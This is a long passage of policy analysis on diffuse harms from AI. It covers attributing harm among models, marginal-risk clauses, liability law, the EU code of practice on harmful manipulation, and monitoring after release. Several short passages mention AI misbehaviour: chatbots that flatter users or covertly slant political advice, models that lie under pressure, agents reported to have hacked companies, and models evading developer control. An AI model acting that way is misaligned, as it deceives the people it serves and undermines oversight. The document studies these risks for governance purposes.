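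Companies also hold the results of their own experiments. Change.org tested versions of its petition tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. If it assigned users at random, as such tests usually do, the results would be better evidence than the comparison with Australia. Corpus and colleagues had to leave out all 82,504 petitions from that period because they didn't know which users had access to the tool. AI developers also compare versions of their chatbots on users, and they seldom publish what they find about users' well-being or beliefs.

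The 2020 election study shows that a company can give researchers more access without controlling the results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied data and staff, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication. But if Meta had refused to take part, outsiders couldn't have forced it to.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include harm to elections, public health and mental well-being. A national regulator vets each request, and the company can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

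Lawmakers designed these rules mainly for social media, online shops and search engines. A chatbot falls under them only if the Commission designates it as a platform or search engine, and a model that people run on their own computers leaves no central logs to request. Researchers could still use the law to study how AI-written posts spread on social media. To measure how the posts affected people's beliefs, they would also need a comparison group, which is easiest to arrange before a new feature reaches everyone.

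## Attributing a harm to one model among many causes

Suppose a good study finds that people who ask chatbots about their taxes miss more filing deadlines. Because several chatbots are in use, this finding doesn't establish whether a particular model contributed. Whether AI contributed is a statistical question, but whether one model did also depends on what people would have used instead of it. Even if a model did contribute, its developer may not be responsible, because another company may have built the tax app around the model. Responsibility is a question of duty and fairness, and a court may have to decide it even when nobody can measure each model's contribution.

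### The attributable fraction

The attributable fraction is the share of an outcome among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (rate with exposure − rate without it) ÷ rate with exposure

Suppose that 12% of people who use a chatbot miss the tax deadline, and that 10% of the same people would have missed it without the chatbot. The attributable fraction is 2 ÷ 12, or one sixth. Among 10,000 users, 1,200 miss the deadline and 200 of those cases are due to the chatbot, but we can't tell which 200. The 200 is also a net figure, since the chatbot might have misled 500 people into missing the deadline and reminded 300 others in time.

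Leaving out the baseline can make a harm look far larger than it is. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, takes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and calculates that this is 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users. Some of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT. The number of cases attributable to it depends almost entirely on the rate among similar people who don't use it, which nobody has measured well. If that rate were 0.06% (an invented figure), one seventh of the cases, or 90,000 people, would be attributable to ChatGPT. At 0.065%, it would be 45,000.

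### What epidemiology and climate science have

Epidemiologists have used the attributable fraction for decades. Long-term smokers get lung cancer at about 20 times the rate of people who have never smoked, so about 95% of their cases are attributable to smoking. Researchers can trust this figure because they followed the same people for decades, recorded how much they smoked, and learned how smoke damages cells. The effect is also so large that a modest error in the baseline barely changes the fraction, whereas in the tax example, a baseline of 11% instead of 10% would halve it.

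Climate scientists ask the same question about single events. They run a climate model many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without the gases that people have added. If a severe heatwave occurs in 4% of the simulated summers with the added gases and 1% of those without them (these numbers are also invented), the attributable fraction is three quarters. In 2004, scientists used this approach to conclude that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003.

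Researchers have no equivalent of the laws of physics for simulating a society without chatbots, and simulations of people can overestimate an experiment's effects several times over. The baseline is also poor, because the years just before ChatGPT's release fell during the pandemic, whereas weather records go back more than a century. Exposure is harder to measure too, because a person may use three chatbots, each of which changes every few months, and read AI-written text without knowing it.

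### When any of three models would do

Suppose a lobby wants to flood a council with letters, and any of three chatbots could write them. Removing one chatbot would change nothing, because the lobby would use another. Measuring each chatbot's contribution this way would therefore give zero for all three, even though removing all of them would prevent the flood of letters.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to divide such a joint result. Each chatbot's share is the average of what it adds when the chatbots are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Three chatbots can be added in six orders. The first one added accounts for the whole flood, and the others add nothing. Each chatbot comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is a third.

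Removing one model at a time can also overstate each model's share of the harm. If a scheme needs two models to work, this method attributes 100% of the harm to each, for a total of 200%. The Shapley value assigns half the harm to each.

A comment on the blog post *Marginal Risk Is BS* gives a deliberately oversimplified example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first such AI determines the outcome, and it has only a 10% chance of being safe.

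| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer can truthfully claim to add less than three percentage points. But the three developers differ only in their order in the table, so the Shapley value assigns each about 29.8 points. The overlap is large only because each developer's risk is large. If each had a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the third would add almost as much as the first.

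The Shapley value can't replace evidence, because calculating it for ten models requires knowing how much harm each of the 1,024 possible combinations would cause. The result also depends on what counts as one contributor. If one company makes two of the three chatbots in the council example, it gets two thirds of the responsibility when we count models and half when we count companies.

### Marginal-risk clauses

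Several AI companies have safety frameworks that let them take account of what rival models already make possible. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such clauses, explicit or implicit, in at least six of 13 published frameworks.

OpenAI's 2025 framework permits weaker safeguards if the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google's 2026 framework is looser. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. Google's provision covers harmful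 manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so it bears most directly on diffuse harms.

Meta's 2025 framework set the strictest causal test. A model reached the critical threshold only if a disaster "would not occur without this particular model". If three models could each enable the same disaster, none would reach the threshold. Substitutes can also affect which risks a company tests for. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks as especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

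There is a reasonable case for these clauses. A safeguard costs money and sometimes blocks legitimate users, and it does little good if anyone who wants to misuse the model can switch to another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends lighter measures for open models well below the frontier for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. This conclusion could be right even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it.

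Williams and colleagues point out that the argument from substitutes holds only if people with bad intentions know about the riskier substitute, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. A developer would also have to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, even though it struggles to judge its own.

For many diffuse harms, the argument fails for the simpler reason that each model harms its own users. A terrorist may need only one unsafe model, but if a developer weakens its chatbot's safeguards against encouraging delusions, that chatbot's users are worse off whatever a rival's chatbot does. Williams and colleagues make this point about mental health, and it applies equally to wrong answers about taxes or voting.

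Comparing a model's risk with a baseline can also hide a steady increase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some developers use their own previous model as the baseline. If each of 20 successive releases raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total risk would end up about 2.7 times as high, although no developer would have reported an increase of more than 5%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises Microsoft's framework for making its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

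Another objection is moral. *Marginal Risk Is BS* compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That laboratory's conduct would still be unacceptable even if a second one were just as careless.

Anthropic's policy deals with some of these problems through disclosure. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it would add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about rivals' models and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report.

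Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions of the policy started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors didn't match them. Since February 2026, the policy has started with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Disclosure makes a gradual rise in risk easier to notice, but a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would help measure it.

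### Tying content to a model

A developer's logs are the best evidence that a model produced a particular text. But outsiders can't search them, and they don't cover models that people run on their own computers.

A watermark puts evidence of the source in the content itself. In one method for text, the software uses a secret rule to mark about half of the possible words at each point as preferred, and makes the model choose those slightly more often. If 65% of the words in a watermarked text are preferred, instead of the expected 50%, a 200-word text contains 130 of them. Chance alone would produce that many or more in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. A 20-word post would contain 13, and chance would produce at least that many about 13% of the time. Watermarks of this kind therefore work poorly on short social media posts. In longer texts, rewriting can remove them.

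Provenance records are signed data attached to a file that describe where it came from and which software made or edited it. They are useful for images and video, but a screenshot of the file doesn't include them. Since people can strip both kinds of mark or use an open model that never adds them, a missing mark is poor evidence that a person made the content.

Some lawyers want these marks to identify the user as well. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, propose that courts treat an image generator as defective if anyone can use it to make untraceable sexual images of real people. Companies could link images to users through registered accounts or recorded internet addresses. They accept that tracing can discourage legitimate creative work, and suggest that companies might trace only images and videos of real people. They expect the same safeguards to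 reduce some of the harm from political fakes too, although free speech law may prevent similar claims about those.

Even perfect provenance would show only where content came from, not whether a fake video changed anyone's vote. Some harms, such as an insurer never hiring a trainee, leave no file to examine.

### Shared causes in court

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test fails when other causes would have been enough to produce the same harm, because every defendant can point to the others. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each one liable for failing to protect the worker.

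*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* dealt with a different gap in the evidence. After developing a tumour, Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't show which one had made the pills her mother took. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made her mother's pills.

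Market share was a fair measure because the companies sold essentially the same drug. Chatbots differ more, so if two are equally popular but one gives wrong tax advice 5% of the time and the other 15%, a court dividing damages by risk would assign 25% to the first maker and 75% to the second. People also usually know which chatbot they asked, so the approach would be most useful for anonymous content. It divides a harm among a product's makers only after someone has shown that the product caused it.

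Proving that a model harmed a particular person is hard when the attributable fraction is small. Civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which in statistical terms means an attributable fraction above one half. Suppose each of the 1,200 people who missed the tax deadline paid a $600 fine. If the fraction is one sixth, the chatbot cost them $120,000 in total, but all 1,200 would lose in court. A court that awarded damages in proportion to probability could give each of them $100. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that group lawsuits could provide such a remedy, because some injuries from AI can be proved only through statistics about a group.

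No court appears to have applied market-share liability to an AI model. The recent cases mostly concern identifiable victims and a known product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), about a teenager who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot, the court treated the app as a product. Hilbert notes that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied the underlying technology while knowing the risks. That extends responsibility to other companies behind the same chatbot, but doesn't divide it among the makers of competing chatbots.

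Several proposals also focus on the chain of developers, deployers and users. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat developers of the most capable models as manufacturers under product liability law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, found that some blame shifts from an AI system to its user, which leaves the victim undercompensated if the user can't pay. It proposes joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users, so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. This protects victims, but a company that played a small part in the harm could have to pay for all of it.

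Hilbert would divide responsibility according to how specifically each party's decisions shaped the harmful output and how foreseeable the harm was. Where shares are hard to prove, he suggests borrowing from existing schemes, such as American rules that make polluters share the cost of cleaning contaminated land. The scheme closest to *Sindell* is the US vaccine injury fund. A tax on every dose pays for it, so contributions rise with sales. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

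A fund of this kind might suit economic disruption better than lawsuits, which generally require someone to have done wrong. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law should cover more economic and emotional injuries, but only when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Software that drafts an insurer's letters well does not behave that way. A levy on AI use could pay to retrain school leavers without anyone having to prove which model had kept them from getting a job. The government would still need to estimate AI's total effect to set the rate.

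## Harmful manipulation in the EU code of practice and in company frameworks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for systemic risks before release, whereas a court can divide the cost of a harm only after it has happened. A code of practice under the Act lists four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They must therefore assess harmful manipulation, a largely diffuse harm, through the same procedure as biological threats.

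### Who signed and what the EU can enforce

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues explain how a developer can assess such risks and keep them acceptable.

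The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that haven't signed have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means. Under the code's own terms, even following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. That chapter applies to few companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed between 5 and 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

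Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying obligations. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

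The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, though lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. A hack gives investigators a date and a victim to start from, but they would have neither if a chatbot slightly influenced millions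 of users.

The office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The drafters of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

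### What counts as harmful manipulation

Appendix 1.4 of the code describes harmful manipulation as a risk from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The influence can be aimed at whole populations or a few high-stakes decision-makers, through means such as persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. Each part of this definition affects what a developer has to test.

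The word "strategic" suggests that someone is pursuing a goal. A government that uses a model to run a thousand false accounts clearly qualifies. A chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong registration deadline probably doesn't, even if it prevents many people from voting. A developer might also train a chatbot on users' ratings and end up with one that flatters them into bad decisions. It is less clear whether the definition covers this case, because the developer chose to pursue users' approval without choosing the distortion that resulted.

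"Distortion" suggests that people end up with worse beliefs or act against their own interests. But the code also lists persuasion as a means, and trials of persuasion don't separate the effects of sound arguments from those of manipulation. A developer that reports such a trial has measured something broader than the risk the code describes.

The two kinds of target involve very different dangers. Manipulating a large population is a diffuse harm, unlike talking a central banker into leaking an interest-rate decision. A trial with thousands of ordinary adults can help assess the first danger but provides little evidence about the second.

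The code particularly emphasizes multi-turn interactions (conversations with several exchanges) and influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect. Manipulation can count without either feature, so a single convincing fake video could still qualify. But a developer that tested only single messages would miss the multi-turn interactions the code emphasizes.

Undetected influence is hard to test because participants in many trials know that a chatbot will try to persuade them. New EU rules require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but users can know this and still not notice that every answer favours one party. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion came closest to this situation and found very little effect.

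Manipulation also does not clearly meet the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models, because small open models can be strongly persuasive too, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. The safety chapter's drafters wanted the Commission to state that the obligations cover only risks specific to the most advanced models. On that reading, a developer could argue that much of the risk from persuasion falls outside the Act. The code's signatories still have to assess manipulation, because Appendix 1.4 names it explicitly.

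### From a scenario to a release decision

Suppose a company wants to release a new chatbot four months before a national election (an invented example). If it follows the code, it has to do the following:

1. **Write scenarios.** In one, a party uses the model to run false accounts. In another, the chatbot itself favours a candidate when voters ask for advice. The code leaves the number of scenarios and their detail to the company.
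2. **Model the risk.** The company sets out the pathways from the model to the harm, using at least state-of-the-art methods. It also gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and interviews with experts.
3. **Evaluate the model.** The code's examples of methods include benchmarks, experiments on human uplift and simulations. The company must also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that it didn't expect.
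4. **Estimate probability and severity.** The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
5. **Compare the result with tiers.** A tier is a level of risk, and works much like a capability threshold. The company defines its tiers in advance and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests.
6. **Decide.** If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.
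7. **Report and monitor.** The AI Office gets a report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it agrees that the company is acting in good faith. The company then watches for signs that its assessment was wrong.

The fifth step is the hardest for manipulation. Samwald and colleagues require tiers to be measurable and to refer to a model's capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. A signatory may use different criteria for a systemic risk that tiers don't suit, unless it is one of the four risks in Appendix 1.4. Manipulation is one of those four, so a signatory must set tiers for it even though it is diffuse.

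The code also calls for companies to forecast when their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Such forecasts need a scale for comparing successive models. Time horizons provide one for software tasks, but developers have no shared equivalent for persuasion.

Companies can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must also score at most slightly higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. This comparison could easily miss a change in persuasiveness, which can differ greatly even between two versions of the same model.

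Outside researchers may be able to catch some of these mistakes. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

### What the Taskforce discussed

A Taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, tries to make companies apply the code consistently. At its third meeting, in March 2026, it discussed how to write realistic scenarios for manipulation. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, people might encounter manipulation through a chatbot, an application or widely distributed AI-generated content. Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for testing AI, proposed sorting scenarios by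 the context in which people are exposed.

Sorting them this way is useful because the context largely determines the test. Researchers can test a chatbot by running a trial in which people talk to it. To test an application, they also need to know what instructions another company has given the model. For a wave of social media posts, the number of people who see them matters more than how persuasive each post is, and the developer may not know that number.

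After sorting scenarios by context, a developer still needs to judge how serious each one is by estimating how many people it would affect and how much. For example, a companion app might have 50,000 devoted users and a search assistant 50 million casual ones. The Taskforce also discussed simulating real-world conditions, but simulated users would be a poor basis for estimating these effects.

### Single events and gradual change

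The code's rules on serious incidents suit harms that happen at a particular time. The deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
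| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A first report must include the start and end dates, the victim or affected group, and "the chain of events" that led to the incident. Suppose a slanted chatbot switches 6,000 votes (again, an invented figure) over three months. The company could give rough dates and name voters as the affected group, but there would be no single chain of events to report. It might also be unclear whether the slant breached any legal duty. Most importantly, the company would probably learn of the effect only from a study that ended after the election, so a 15-day deadline would do little to limit the damage.

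Other parts of the code do allow for diffuse harm. Under the code, a risk can count as more systemic if it grows with a model's reach, sets off other risks or is hard to reverse. It also lists the number of users, the vulnerability of the social environment and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. Samwald and colleagues also call on developers to extrapolate current adoption rates. A developer that did this could count a small effect on 100 million people as a serious risk.

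Appendix 1.1 gives further examples that developers must draw on when listing possible risks. They include concentration of power and risks to democratic processes, economic security and public mental health. This is the main way the code could cover economic disruption and weakened institutions. But each developer decides which of these are systemic risks from its model. It could leave out job losses by arguing that cheaper models can also do the work, such as drafting an insurer's letters, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models.

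This discretion was controversial during drafting. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a letter from seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. They objected that the third draft made it "suddenly entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text requires developers to consider such risks, but it doesn't require them to conclude that any are systemic.

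### How companies have responded

Before the code came out, companies mostly left manipulation out of their safety frameworks. OpenAI had just removed persuasion from its own. Microsoft's February 2025 framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Anthropic recognised in its 2024 policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it thought the capability was too poorly understood.

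Google went further in September 2025 by adding its exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this is likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google treats manipulation as less urgent than some other dangers because the harm is slower and society has defences against it. This reasoning is reasonable for a false story that journalists have weeks to correct, but less convincing for influence that nobody notices or that makes people distrust journalists.

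Google DeepMind has done more than other developers to make its level testable, notably with its nine-study manipulation experiment. But the level has no numerical threshold, so deciding whether a model that persuades people to switch between two imaginary funds could also cause severe harm still requires judgment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation but sets no tiers for it, and favours monitoring after release. There is a good case for this approach, since OpenAI has found real influence operations by watching how people use its products, and no pre-release test could have identified the operators. However, OpenAI signed the code, which requires both monitoring and tiers for manipulation. The code leaves some room for alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety, so the AI Office may have to decide whether monitoring alone is enough. Monitoring is also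 better at finding misuse than at measuring effects, because usage logs don't include a comparison group.

xAI took a narrower approach in its 2025 framework. It set a limit on how often a model could lie in MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict the answers they give without pressure. A model had to lie less than half the time. This produces a clear result, and deception is one of the means in the code's definition. But a model could pass and still mislead people with carefully selected facts, and a limit of one half is very permissive.

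Companies can also appeal to what their competitors do, and Google's marginal-risk clause allows this in the case of manipulation. The AI Office told the Taskforce in July 2026 that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

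The public can't fully compare these approaches. Signatories give the AI Office their complete frameworks and nearly unredacted reports on each model, but they are only required to publish summaries, and only when publication helps assess or reduce systemic risk. The office may therefore have seen better tests for manipulation than any company has published.

### California's single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. But the law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines much more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

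The incident must also be one of three kinds, none of which is voter persuasion: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a chatbot's bad financial advice costs 20 million people $100 each. The losses would total $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but no single incident would have caused them. Under the EU code, the chatbot's reach would be a reason to treat the risk as more serious. A developer could therefore comply with California's law without testing for manipulation, but signatories of the EU code must test for it.

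The narrow definition has the advantage of being easier to apply. After a disaster, it is usually possible to establish how many people died and whether there was a single cause. But two reasonable companies could disagree about whether the EU's definition of harmful manipulation includes an unplanned political slant.

### Has the category produced usable tests?

Developers can already measure both a model's propensity to manipulate and its efficacy in conversation. Propensity is cheaper to test, but under the code developers can't define tiers by propensity alone. They have to use capabilities, which for manipulation means efficacy, and measuring efficacy requires trials with people.

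The main obstacle is choosing the level at which to set a tier. Existing chatbots have moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. If a company had set a tier at 5 points, models would have exceeded it in 2025 without any demonstrated effect on an election. If it set the tier at 40 points, it could release almost any model. Both tiers would be measurable, but neither would separate acceptable from unacceptable risks.

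The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticizes the code's abstract language and calls for a list of concrete threats to elections, such as vote suppression. The group is wrong that the code mentions risks to democracy only under manipulation, since Appendix 1.1 also mentions them. Its proposal would still make tests easier to design. For example, a developer could check a model's answers about voting deadlines in every EU language. A slow drift in opinion would be harder to list as a concrete threat, and even harder to test for.

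The code permits a better kind of tier, because a company may combine capability with risk estimates and other suitable measures. Reach is an obvious one to include. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot moves opinion by 2 points among the 20% of voters who discuss politics with it, while a specialised campaign tool moves opinion by 5 points but reaches only 0.5% of voters. If 40% of each effect lasts until election day, the chatbot shifts average opinion by 0.16 points and the campaign tool by 0.01. Tiers based on capability alone would rank the campaign tool as more dangerous, but including reach would correctly put the chatbot first.

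A developer could estimate such a tier before release from a trial and its own forecasts of use, then correct it as real figures came in. The estimate would be rough and wouldn't cover attempts to manipulate a few powerful people. Companies would also need to use the same trial design, because an effect measured against one-sided cards can't be compared with one measured against no persuasion. The Taskforce could agree on a design, and the AI Office could then compare companies without running its own trials.

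## Monitoring and regulation that adjust after release

Before release, a developer can only guess most of the numbers needed to estimate a diffuse harm, such as how many people a chatbot will reach. A government or company can leave more of the decision until after release by monitoring a few indicators, acting when one crosses an agreed level, and revising that level as evidence comes in. OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation is a loose version of this approach, without the agreed level.

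### Six choices to make in advance

Suppose a government wants to act on the earlier example of a warning threshold, a one-fifth drop in the hiring of young claims clerks. It would have to choose six things (the numbers are invented):

1. **Indicator.** The number of claims clerks aged 22 to 25 that insurers hire each month, from payroll records.
2. **Baseline.** Hiring in similar office jobs that AI barely affects.
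3. **Trigger.** Hiring stays 20% below the baseline for two quarters in a row.
4. **Authority.** The labour ministry can act without a new vote in parliament.
5. **Response.** Insurers get a subsidy for each trainee they take on.
6. **Review.** After a year, an independent body checks whether the subsidy worked and whether 20% was the right level.

The unemployment rate is a more obvious indicator because governments publish it every month, but it could miss this harm. If young people in exposed occupations hold 4% of all jobs and a fifth of those jobs disappear, national unemployment rises by at most about 0.8 percentage points. Experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) also think the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

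Other indicators can cross a threshold for reasons unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that workers' share of US income fell to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the economist Gregory Daco says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom.

The trigger for a response has to balance speed against false alarms. Waiting for a second bad quarter rules out many chance dips but adds three months to the delay. The authority to respond is easier to overlook than the trigger. A statistics office can publish alarming figures for years without anyone having the power or duty to act on them.

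### Adaptation and resilience

Most safety measures change what a model can do or who can use it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect such measures to become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers can build a given model. They therefore also want adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. They divide the path to harm into use, initial harm and later impact, with one kind of measure for each. Their examples for election manipulation include these:

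| Measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly | Platforms require proof that an account holder is human |
| Defence | Makes it less likely that the use causes harm | Campaigns teach people to assess AI-generated content critically |
| Remedy | Limits the damage once people have been misled | Officials investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |

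Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. Bernardi and colleagues would require robust evidence of manipulation before a rerun, and a chatbot's slight slant would rarely leave such evidence.

Adaptation is also a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt in this way. They acknowledge that the cycle can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

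In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for resilience, but they start from the expectation that AI will spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They therefore worry more about job losses, inequality and the erosion of trust than about a takeover by superintelligent machines. They use Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In practice, this means acting before a harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

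Narayanan and Kapoor sort such policies into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds technical expertise and institutional capacity. The third includes early warning systems and the reporting of adverse events. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. The fourth promotes competition and open models, which could make a superintelligence harder to control.

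Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, whereas Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside limits on models. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. If the pace picked up, a warning system built for slow change might be useless. But this disagreement is mostly about future dangers. A review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and job losses.

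### Drug safety

Medicine has the longest record of catching harms after release. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people, too few to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports once a drug is on sale.

Monitoring after release worked well for RotaShield, a vaccine for infants that the US approved in August 1998. By July 1999, 15 reports of a rare bowel blockage had led health officials to suspend their recommendation, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

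Monitoring after release worked badly for the painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common anyway, so a doctor had little reason to blame the drug for any one of them. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but the manufacturer argued that the other drug protected the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after a trial against a placebo. A scientist at the US drug regulator and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

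Most diffuse harms from AI, such as loneliness, missed deadlines and failed job applications, were already common before chatbots, as heart attacks were before the painkiller Vioxx. An increase in a common problem is harder to trace to its cause than an increase in a rare one, such as bowel blockage. Since Vioxx, the US drug regulator has built a system that searches insurance and medical records for such increases, but no comparable records link people's chatbot use to what happens to them afterwards.

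### Audits of online platforms

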